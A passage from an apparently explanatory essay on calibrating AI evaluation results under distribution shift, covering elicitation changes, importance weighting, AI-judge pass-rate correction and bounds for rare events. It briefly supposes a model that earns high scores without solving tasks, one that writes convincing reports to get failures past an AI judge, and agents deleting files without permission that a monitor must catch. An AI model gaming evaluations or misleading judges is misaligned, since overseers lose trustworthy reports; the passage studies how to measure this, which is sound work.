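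Evaluators often want to know instead whether the model *can* solve the task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify a language model with the function its parameters compute, and count prompts, sampling settings and scaffolding as background conditions of the test. On this account, success with a stronger scaffold can show that the model had a capability all along, in which case an earlier label of "no" was a mistake. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), by contrast, say in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The earlier "no" would then still be true of the earlier configuration, but wouldn't apply to the new one.

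Either way, the evaluator can't carry over the old negatives. Suppose the label is "the model can solve this task", and 60 of the 200 top-bin cases are negative because the model failed with the scaffold used at the time. With a better scaffold, the same model solves 20 of those 60. The bin's positive rate rises from 140/200 = 0.70 to 160/200 = 0.80 while the old runs and their scores stay the same, which is concept shift inside the calibration set.

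An evaluator can notice it only if they know which elicitation produced each label, and published work often leaves this out. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

An old rate is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the rate under better elicitation only if the new method keeps the old one as an option. Suppose the label is positive if at least one method in a set $M$ solves the task. Adding a method to $M$ can change a label from negative to positive but never the reverse, so the rate over a fixed set of cases cannot fall.

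Replacing an elicitation method can lower the success rate, even if the new method solves tasks that the old one didn't. For example, with a new scaffold that makes it check every step, an agent might solve 30 of the 60 tasks it failed earlier but run out of budget on 40 of the 140 it solved. The rate would fall from 140/200 = 0.70 to 130/200 = 0.65 with the new scaffold alone. If the evaluator counts a success with either scaffold, the rate would be 170/200 = 0.85.

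"Keeping the old method as an option" is also a stricter condition than it sounds. If the two methods share a fixed amount of compute, the old one gets less than before and may now fail. If the agent has to submit a single answer, it may choose the wrong one.

The argument also covers a fixed set of cases, but the cases in a bin change when their scores change. Suppose the evaluator rescores everything under the stronger method. No label goes from "yes" to "no", and 100 cases move up into the top bin, 40 of them positive. The bin's rate falls from 0.70 (140/200) to 0.60 (180/300), even though the model has lost no ability.

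### Two worlds with the same scores

An evaluator who records task length can detect a shift in the task mix from unlabelled data, but a change in the rates may not show up in that data at all.

Next quarter's runs could have exactly the same distribution of scores and task lengths as the labelled ones. If nothing else has changed, the top bin's true rate is still 0.70. But if a new model gets high scores while solving the tasks less often, the rate could be 0.50. Without new labels, the evaluator has the same data in both cases, so any calculation gives the same answer. That answer is wrong by at least 0.10 in one of the cases, because no number is closer than 0.10 to both 0.70 and 0.50. Collecting more unlabelled runs doesn't help, because they too have the same distribution in both cases.

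The scores in World B could also come from a world in which every top-bin run fails, or from one in which every run succeeds. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the change can therefore say only that the new rate is between 0 and 1.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, even with all the old labelled data and unlimited new unlabelled data, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift determines exactly how likely each label is for each input. The theory paper *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example in which the old and new data differ only in how cases are labelled, and no amount of unlabelled data settles which features to rely on.

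Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions of the required kind, but they can give different answers from the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with normally distributed inputs, and it also happens with a score that has only two values. Suppose half of the old runs scored high, and 80% of the high-scoring runs and 20% of the low-scoring runs succeeded. In the new batch, only 32% score high. Under covariate shift, a high-scoring run still has an 80% chance of success.

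Under label shift, positives still score high 80% of the time and negatives 20% of the time, so 32% of all runs score high only if the base rate is 20%. Of every 100 new runs, 16 are then high-scoring positives and 16 are high-scoring negatives, so a high-scoring run has a 50% chance of being positive. The unlabelled batch is fully consistent with both explanations.

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift if the distribution of new scores doesn't match any mixture of the old distributions for successes and failures. It can't rule out concept shift, because the same scores could occur with any chance of success at each score.

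In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two populations with the same unlabelled data, where one class of case needs a higher cut-off in one population than in the other. A method that uses no new labels but keeps its guarantee for every class in both populations has to output larger prediction sets than necessary in one of them. For an evaluator, the equivalent would be to report "somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70" for both populations. Han and colleagues note that the result doesn't apply if the evaluator can justify assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the two populations differ.

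Label-free methods can still work. Garg and colleagues' own method finds the threshold at which the share of old cases scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. It then uses the share of new cases above the same threshold as its estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works when confidence and accuracy fall together, as they evidently did for most of those shifts, but it would give the same estimate in worlds A and B.

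### Runs, tasks and models

An exchangeability assumption always applies to particular units, such as runs or tasks. A thousand runs of one model support claims about further runs of that model, with the same elicitation, on tasks from the same source. If those runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, as in the earlier example, the sample size is 1,000 for claims about more attempts at those tasks but closer to 100 for claims about new tasks.

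Statisticians call repeated attempts of this kind clustered data. If the labels of two runs on the same task have correlation $\rho$, then with $m$ runs per task the variance of an average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the runs were independent.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between repeated runs on the same problem for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. The median correlation was 0.744. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Treating the runs as independent made confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide for the same 99 problems. With a correlation of 0.744, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would give about as much information on average success on new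 tasks as 130 independent runs.

That correlation comes from one benchmark at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers vary less. Zhou and colleagues expect repeated attempts to be more useful on benchmarks with more problems of medium difficulty. The same issue can arise without repeated attempts. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on a reading-comprehension test tripled when the calculation accounted for several questions sharing a passage.

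Those corrections concern averages and large samples. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) address finite samples in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. As in a random-effects model, each group (here, a task) has its own distribution, drawn at random from a population of distributions. Random-effects models usually also assume that these distributions have a particular shape, such as normal, but Dunn and colleagues do not. They point out that a case from a new group is not exchangeable with the pooled data if any old group contributes more than one case. Their simplest remedy is to pick one case at random from each group, which leaves a sample of independent cases.

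Keeping one random attempt per task also makes the binning theorem valid again. This leaves 100 independent runs, or 20 per bin, and the formula gives a margin of 0.35 instead of 0.11. The new margin is much wider, but the margin of 0.11 was never valid for new tasks in this design.

Dunn and colleagues also average over many random subsamples, which makes the results more stable. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$, although coverage stayed near $1-\alpha$ or higher in their simulations. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the cases by giving every group the same total weight. Their method assumes that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the cases within each group are too, which they call hierarchical exchangeability.

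These proofs still assume that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones. When the source changes, researchers can only check empirically whether the guarantees hold, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) acknowledges for robot-control models on unseen tasks.

For a claim about the next model, each model is a group. Suppose the 1,000 runs came from five models, with 200 runs each, and the models' true rates in the top bin are 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, which average 0.70. If the next model is exchangeable with these five, its rate is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so there is a one-in-six chance that it is below 0.55, and the data don't limit how far below.

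The evaluator needs 19 earlier models for a 90% chance that the next model's rate falls between the lowest and highest so far, since the chance of falling outside is $2/(19+1)$. Labelling more runs from the same five models doesn't change this. Standard statistical tests are also unreliable with so few clusters (here, models). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

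If the models are exchangeable, 0.70 is still the expected rate for a model the evaluator hasn't seen yet. But people deciding whether to release a particular model care about that model's rate. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) defines a guarantee closer to what they need, in which the prediction sets must cover, say, 90% of the cases in a new environment, with high probability over which environment is drawn.

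The bigger difficulty is that successive models usually aren't exchangeable. If six models were exchangeable, the chance that each outperformed the one released before it would be 1 in 720. Developers aim for that pattern, and an evaluator who sees it in the records has good evidence that the models aren't exchangeable. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so five models may amount to fewer than five independent draws.

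*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) requires exchangeable groups, and also requires the number of cases in each old group to be unrelated to how that group behaves. An evaluator who pays for extra labels whenever a model looks dangerous would violate this second condition.

Their method requires a few labels from the new group. It uses some of them to adapt the predictions to that group and combines the rest with the older groups' data. It still assumes the new group is exchangeable with the old ones.

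Calibration can also use labels from the new model alone. Dunn and colleagues treat predictions for a group that already has data as a separate problem, and one solution uses only that group's cases. These are exchangeable with the group's later cases, however much the group differs from others. A useful 90% prediction set then requires at least ten labelled cases. If the developer updates the model or its scaffold, those labels also come from an earlier system, which is why *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) recommends recalibrating on fresh data from the updated agent.

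## What reweighting old labels can and cannot restore

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the old labels still show how often runs on each kind of task succeed, and the evaluator only has to change how much each label counts. Each labelled case gets an importance weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the frequency of cases with recorded features $x$ in the calibration set and $q(x)$ is their frequency in the new population.

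Suppose again that long tasks rise from a quarter of the top bin to three quarters. A run on a long task then gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a run on a short task gets 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Gupta and colleagues replace the ordinary bin rate with a weighted one, which divides the weight of the positives by the weight of all the labelled cases in the bin:

$$\hat r_w = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

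| Runs in the top bin | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Positive | Weight of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 150 | 1/3 | 50 | 120 | 40 |
| Long tasks | 50 | 3 | 150 | 20 | 60 |
| All | 200 | | 200 | 140 | 100 |

The weighted rate is 100/200 = 0.50, which is the true rate in the new population, and the evaluator needed no new labels to find it. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the weighted rate, so weights from the whole task suite would work too. In the earlier example, long tasks had to rise from 50% to 90% of the suite to fill three quarters of the bin. That gives weights of 1.8 for long tasks and 0.2 for the rest, still a ratio of nine to one.

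### Effective sample size

The new rate of 0.50 is less precise than the old 0.70, because three quarters of it depends on only 50 runs. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones, measures the loss. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the usual formula, which they describe as a heuristic:

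$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{200^2}{150 \times \tfrac19 + 50 \times 9} \approx 86.$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, gives a rigorous margin for a bin rate because Hoeffding's inequality also covers weighted averages, with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of the number of cases. As long as the weights reproduce the new shares exactly, as they do here, the margin for the top bin grows from 0.11 to about 0.16. If only two of the 200 labelled runs had been on long tasks, each would have needed a weight of 75, and the effective sample size would have been less than four.

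Gupta and colleagues prove a more general bound. Suppose the evaluator knows the weights exactly and they all lie between $L$ and $U$, with $L \le 1 \le U$. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every weighted bin rate is within

$$c\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{B\log(6B/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the bin's true rate in the new population, where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. In the example, $U/L = 9$, so the squared factor is 81. With 1,000 labels, five bins and $\alpha = 0.1$, the square root is 0.12. Even if $c$ were 1, the bound would be 9.7, which says nothing about a number between 0 and 1. The theorem also has a minimum sample size, which would be about 13,000 labels here if $c$ were 1.

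Most of this factor seems to come from the proof rather than the problem itself. When the largest weight is nine times the smallest, the effective sample size is at least 36% of the actual one. The theorem does show that the error shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, whatever the relationship between features and labels.

Evaluators often have to estimate the weights, and for that case Gupta and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the estimated weights converge to the true ones as unlabelled data accumulates, the weighted rates become calibrated in the limit, but the result gives no margin of error for any finite number of labels. Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and unconstrained.

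With one feature, such as task length, the evaluator can estimate the weights by counting. With many features, a common method is to train a classifier to distinguish new cases from old ones. If the classifier estimates that a case has probability $\hat p$ of being new, the case's weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. When Tibshirani and colleagues did this with random forests, the estimated probability was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weight infinite, so they capped the probability at 0.99.

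Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weights need only use one simple variable if its distribution has changed but everything else about a case depends on it as before. For example, an evaluator whose new suite differs only in its share of long tasks can weight by task length and ignore the text of the transcripts. This works only if runs on tasks of a given length look the same as before, and a new model's runs may not.

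### Kinds of task with no labels

Suppose that 20% of the top-bin runs in the new suite are on week-long tasks, and the calibration set contains no such tasks. Their weight would be 0.20/0, which is undefined. The weighted estimate can describe only the other 80% of runs. If the true rate for those is 0.50, the rate for the whole bin is

$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2\,r,$$

where $r$ is the success rate on week-long tasks. It could be anything from 0.40 to 0.60, and the old labels can't narrow the range. The theorems exclude this situation by assuming that every kind of case in the new population also occurs in the old one, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity.

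Coarse records can hide the problem. An evaluator who files week-long tasks under "long" will get finite weights and a single estimate, but that estimate assumes the agent succeeds on week-long tasks as often as it did on the much shorter ones in the calibration set.

### Weighted exchangeability

The proofs for Venn predictors and conformal prediction pool the labelled cases with the new one and use exchangeability for one purpose, which is to show that the new case is equally likely to be any case in the pool. Tibshirani and colleagues replace this assumption with weighted exchangeability. Cases $z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}$ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

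$$f(z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i(z_i)\; g(z_1, \dots, z_{n+1}),$$

where $g$ doesn't depend on the order of the cases. If every $w_i$ equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the labelled cases have $w_i = 1$ and the new case has the importance weight $w(x)$. The probability that the new case is case $i$ in the pool is then $w(x_i)/\sum_j w(x_j)$.

If a new top-bin run is on a long task, the pool contains 150 short-task runs and 51 long-task runs, with a total weight of 203. Each long-task run has a probability of 3/203, or about 1.5%, of being the new one, and each short-task run has a probability of about 0.16%. Under ordinary exchangeability, every run would have a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%.

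With these probabilities, conformal prediction regains its guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a shift with known weights. Across 5,000 random splits, intervals with a 90% target contained the outcome 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, about as much as it did on unshifted data with only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases, so the formula for effective sample size accounted for the loss of precision. The weights were easy to estimate, though, because the data had only five features and one estimation method could represent the shift exactly.

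As *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) points out, the weighted guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, not for each one.

### Weighted Venn–Abers predictors

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, extend the method to Venn–Abers predictors and give, to their knowledge, the first guarantee for such predictors under a shift. Every case, including the new one, is weighted in the two isotonic regressions, and the procedure is otherwise unchanged. If the weights are correct, $P_Y$, the member of the pair that corresponds to the true label, is exactly calibrated in the new population. The proof differs only in treating the new case as a weighted draw from the pool, and the result has the same limits as the ordinary one.

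With fixed bins, the pair for a run in the top bin is 100/203 and 103/203 (about 0.493 and 0.507) if the task is long, and about 0.499 and 0.501 if it is short. The interval is wider for the long task because a new long-task run has nine times the weight of a short-task one. Unlike the ordinary Venn interval, the weighted one therefore widens for kinds of case that the calibration set under-represents. It still doesn't depend on how often the new runs succeed.

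Jonkers and Ziegel also allow for uncertain weights. The evaluator sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight and reports the lowest and highest probabilities that weights within those limits could produce. If the limits contain all the true weights at once with probability $1-\alpha$, the wider interval contains the calibrated probability with at least that probability. For a bin, the probability is lowest when the positives have their lowest weights and the negatives have their highest.

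In the example, if every weight could be off by 20% in either direction, the interval for a long-task run would widen to 0.39 to 0.61. Much of that width comes from allowing two runs on long tasks to have different weights. If runs on tasks of the same length must share a weight, the interval narrows to about 0.47 to 0.54.

In simulations with numerical outcomes and five features, intervals with a 90% target covered 83% to 88% of outcomes without weights and 91% to 94% with true or estimated weights. Allowing for uncertainty in the weights raised coverage to between 95% and 97%. Weighting also brought coverage close to 90% when Jonkers and Ziegel tried the method on laboratory data about engineered virus shells. But under the strongest shift the effective sample size fell sharply, and forecasts from weighted binning and isotonic regression could be slightly less accurate than unweighted ones.

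### When the base rate changes

Under label shift, the weight of a case depends on its label instead of its features. If the base rate goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, positives get the weight $\pi'/\pi$ and negatives get $(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)$. By Bayes' rule, a probability $p$ in the old population becomes $p'$ in the new one, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

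Suppose a bin has a rate of 0.30 in a population with a base rate of 20%, and the base rate then falls to 2%. The odds for the whole population fall from 0.25 to 0.0204, so the prior-odds correction multiplies the bin's odds by 0.0204/0.25 = 0.082. This lowers the bin's odds from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.035, a probability of about 3.4%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 old cases, 2,000 are positive, and the bin might hold 300 of them along with 700 of the 8,000 negatives. Among 10,000 new cases, 200 are positive and 9,800 are negative. If the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged, the bin now holds 30 positives and about 858 negatives, so about 3.4% of its cases (30/888) are positive. An evaluator who kept reporting 0.30 would overstate the risk almost ninefold.

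Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that the correction is exact when the true bin rates are known. When the evaluator has only estimates, they show that the error in the corrected rate is at most $2\kappa$ times the error in the old rate, plus a term for errors in the weights, where $\kappa$ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the example, $\kappa = 1.225/0.1 = 12.25$, so the bound allows the error in the corrected rate to be more than 24 times the error in the old rate.

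The correction's effect on the margin of error depends on the bin. A higher old rate always gives a higher new one, so an evaluator who knows both base rates can apply the correction to each end of the old range. A rate of 30% with a margin of 11 percentage points becomes a range of 1.9% to 5.4%, but a rate of 97% with a margin of 2 points becomes a range of 61% to 89%. Each negative in the 97% bin now counts about 12 times as much as each positive, so a small error in the old share of negatives greatly changes the new rate.

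Some prediction sets do not require knowing the new base rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a method that calibrates separately on the positives and the negatives. Its guarantee holds within each class, so it also holds at any base rate. This is true for any finite number of labels, but the sets are larger.

### Correcting an AI judge's pass rate

To correct a probability, the evaluator needs the new base rate, and under label shift the scores alone are enough to estimate it. Suppose an AI judge passes a fraction $q_1$ of true successes (its sensitivity) and rejects a fraction $q_0$ of failures (its specificity). If a fraction $\theta$ of runs are successes, the judge passes a fraction $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all runs. Solving for $\theta$ gives

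$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes it for AI judges. If $q_0 = q_1 = 0.8$ and the judge passes 32% of the new runs, the estimated base rate is 0.12/0.6 = 20%, the same as label shift implied in the earlier example with a two-valued score.

The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides any error in the pass rate by $J$, so with $J = 0.2$ the error grows fivefold.

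The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new runs. Suppose a new model writes more convincing reports, so that the judge passes 50% of its failures instead of 20%. If the model truly succeeds on 30% of tasks, the judge passes

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 59\%$$

of its runs. With the old error rates, the correction turns 59% into 65%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

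*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure in real data. Two AI judges graded answers by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

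| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology (percentage points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Sharing the error rates across the models made the estimates worse, and their 95% confidence intervals lay entirely below zero. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful, with Mistral Large's running from −63.5 to +52.8 points. A different method starts from the average label in a sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust that average. It got the direction right but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

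Checking that the judge is equally good on both models helps but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in $J$ between the models, whose true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

A new task suite can break the assumption even when the model stays the same. An agent that used to fail by submitting wrong answers may fail on harder tasks by running out of budget, and those failures may be much easier for a judge to detect.

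### Weighting across subjects

Task weights have had some success when the model stays fixed and only the questions change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. For each question, the method outputs a subset of the six answer options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

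Without weights, every model had pairs of subjects for which coverage was well below 90%, and for several models even the median pair was below 90%. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made large shortfalls less common, but it also made the sets modestly larger. Coverage generally improved most for the pairs where the unweighted method had done worst.

Lin and colleagues estimated the weights from the text of the questions. They converted each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and trained a classifier to tell the two subjects apart. With so many features, a new question's weight can be so large that the method has to output all six answers. They therefore replaced that weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

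This replacement weight allows for the possibility that the new question is harder than any labelled one. They prove that its share of the total weight lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$. With an effective sample size of 86, the share is between 1.1% and 9.7%. With an effective sample size of five, it is at least 17%. That is more than the 10% of questions the method may get wrong, so every set must contain all six answers.

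When the researchers reduced this allowance, coverage could fall below the target for the pairs with the largest shifts, so part of the improvement comes from the allowance. Their guarantee also subtracts a term for how differently the model errs on the old and new questions, which an evaluator can't measure without new labels.

### Task weights and a new model

In the earlier example of a new model that earns high scores without solving the tasks, the top bin's success rates fall from 0.80 to 0.60 on short tasks and from 0.40 to 0.20 on long ones. If the mix of tasks in the bin stays the same, every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate is still 0.70, although the true rate is now 0.50.

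| New population | True rate | Unweighted estimate | Error | Weighted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More long tasks, same model | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same tasks, model that earns high scores without solving them | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| More long tasks, and that model | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| More long tasks, and a model that solves more | 0.68 | 0.70 | +0.02 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

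Weighting removes the error that comes from the shares but leaves the error that comes from the rates. In the last row, the two errors nearly cancelled before weighting, so removing only one makes the estimate much worse. Weighting corrects the shares only if the evaluator takes the weights from the new model's top-bin runs, not from the task suite.

The evaluator cannot use the model as another feature to weight on, because the calibration set contains no runs by the new model. The weight of those runs is undefined, as it was for week-long tasks. Leaving the model out of the features makes the weights finite, but requires assuming that the new model's runs succeed as often as old runs with the same features. Giving more weight to runs by recent models requires a milder version of this assumption.

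In *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, Wang and Qiao (2025) make the weaker assumption that the chances of a positive may change as long as their order doesn't. The deceptive model satisfies this assumption because short tasks are still more likely to be successes than long ones (0.60 against 0.20). The old labels can therefore still show which runs are more likely to be successes. But setting the cut-offs for the method's prediction sets requires knowing how the new successes differ from the old successes and how the new failures differ from the old failures, which takes some labelled runs by the new model.

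## Rare positive labels and conservative bounds

So far the positives have been common, with experts finding 70% of top-bin runs solved. Evaluators also look for events they hope are rare, such as an agent deleting files without permission. If this is the label and its base rate is 1%, 1,000 labelled runs contain about ten positives. The binning theorem still holds, with the same margin of 0.11. For a bin with no positives, it guarantees only that the true rate is at most 0.11, which is eleven times the base rate, so the evaluator can't tell from it whether runs in that bin are safer than average.

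Average calibration error can also be low for a useless map. A map that gives every run a probability of zero has an average error of only 0.01, because only 1% of runs are positive. This is below 0.05, the theoretical upper bound on the average error of five-bin binning with 1,000 labels, even though the map ignores the scores. Log loss would reveal the problem, since a single positive makes the map's loss infinite.

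### A bin with no positives

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold even when the true rate is 50%, where counts vary most. Counts vary much less when the true rate is close to zero, and other bounds give a narrower margin there by accounting for this.

Gupta and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein bound, which depends on how much the labels in a bin vary. If bin $b$ has $N_b$ cases and its labels have variance $\hat V_b$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every bin rate is within

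$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}} + \frac{3\log(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}$$

of its true rate. If all 200 labels in a bin are negative, the variance is zero and only the second term remains. With five bins and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is $3\log(150)/200 \approx 0.075$. This term is a fixed cost, so the bound is worse than Hoeffding's for most bins. For the bin with 140 positives out of 200, the margin would be 0.18 instead of 0.11.

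The exact binomial bound does better by using the probability of the observed count itself. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that 200 independent runs include no positives is $(1-p)^{200}$. The evaluator takes the largest $p$ for which this chance is at least the bin's share of the failure probability, 0.1/5 = 0.02:

$$p = 1 - 0.02^{1/200} \approx 0.019.$$

| Method | Upper bound after 200 negatives | Negatives needed for an upper bound of 0.001 |
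|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.11 | 2,300,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.075 | 15,000 |
| Exact binomial | 0.019 | 3,900 |

A small part of the difference is because the binomial bound here is one-sided, while the other two also limit errors in the other direction. A one-sided Hoeffding bound would be 0.099. If a bin contains positives, the evaluator takes the largest $p$ for which the probability of seeing that many positives or fewer is at least 0.02. Two positives in 200 give an upper bound of 0.037.

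A shortcut called the rule of three follows from the same calculation. For a single bin and a failure probability of 5%, the evaluator solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Two hundred labelled runs with no positives give an upper bound of 1.5% on the positive rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 such runs.

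The runs also have to be independent. If the 200 runs were ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, keeping one attempt per task would leave 20 runs and an upper bound of 0.18 for new tasks. The experts also have to recognise positives. If they notice only half of the unauthorised deletions, 200 clean verdicts give an upper bound of 0.019 on the rate of noticed deletions and 0.039 on the rate of all deletions.

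### Venn–Abers intervals without positives

If a calibration set has no positives at all, the Venn–Abers interval has a simple form. When the evaluator counts the new run as a negative, every label is 0, so $p_0 = 0$. When they count it as a positive, it is the only 1 among zeros, so isotonic regression merges it with all $m$ labelled runs that score at least as high. That makes one positive among $m+1$ runs, and the interval is

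$$\left[0,\ \frac{1}{m+1}\right].$$

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 runs and found no positives. A new run with 99 labelled runs at or above its score gets an interval from 0 to 0.01, but a run that scores higher than every labelled run gets an interval from 0 to 1. Merging the two endpoints into one probability gives $1/(m+2)$, where $m$ is the number of labelled runs at or above the new run's score, so a record score gets 1/2. If the new run is exchangeable with the labelled ones, it has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting a record. A new model whose runs tend to score higher could set records often, and the evaluator would then learn almost nothing from the intervals.

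The upper end of the Venn–Abers interval is not a confidence bound. With 99 negatives at or above the new score, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the true rate among such runs, three times the upper end of the interval. Vovk and Petej prove that the base rate lies between the average lower end and the average upper end, but these are averages over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. If the base rate is 0.3%, about one in twenty calibration sets of 1,000 runs contains no positives. For such a set, an interval computed without the scores runs from 0 to 0.1% and misses the base rate.

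### Calibrating on the positives alone

Podkopaev and Ramdas note that calibrating separately on positives and negatives gives a guarantee that holds at any base rate. But this method uses up labelled positives quickly. Suppose a monitoring system should flag at least 95% of runs with unauthorised deletions. The evaluator collects 19 labelled positives and flags every run that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one. If a new positive is exchangeable with the 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below all the others and is therefore missed is 1/20.

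At a base rate of 1%, finding 19 positives takes about 1,900 randomly chosen runs. Flagging 99% of positives would take 99 labelled positives, or about 9,900 runs. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so with 19 positives there is a 14% chance that the cut-off misses more than a tenth of future positives.

The share of flagged runs that are positive still depends on the base rate. If the monitor flags 95% of positives and 5% of negatives, then among 10,000 runs with a base rate of 1% it flags 95 positives and 495 negatives, so only 16% of the flagged runs are positive.

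Evaluators can get by with fewer labels if they add known positives to the calibration set, perhaps from incident reports or from runs in which the agent was told to misbehave. A set with 200 positives and 800 negatives has a base rate of 20%, so its bin rates are far too high for ordinary runs until the evaluator applies the prior-odds correction. That correction assumes that the added positives score like natural ones. An agent told to delete files may do so openly and score 0.9, while one that deletes them during a long clean-up may score 0.5. A cut-off based on the staged cases would then miss the natural ones.

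Choosing runs by their scores avoids this problem. For example, the evaluator could label the 200 highest-scoring runs out of 10,000, plus a random 800 of the remaining 9,800. Because the choice depends only on the score, the chance of a positive at each score is the same as in the archive, and bin rates need no correction as long as no bin mixes the two groups. Positives with low scores are still hard to rule out. If the 800 random runs include none, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.375%, or about 37 positives among the 9,800, which could be more than the evaluator found among the 200 highest-scoring runs.

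### Limiting the change in the odds

All these bounds apply to the population that supplied the labels. To extend them to a new model without new labels, the evaluator has to assume some limit on how much the model can differ from that population.

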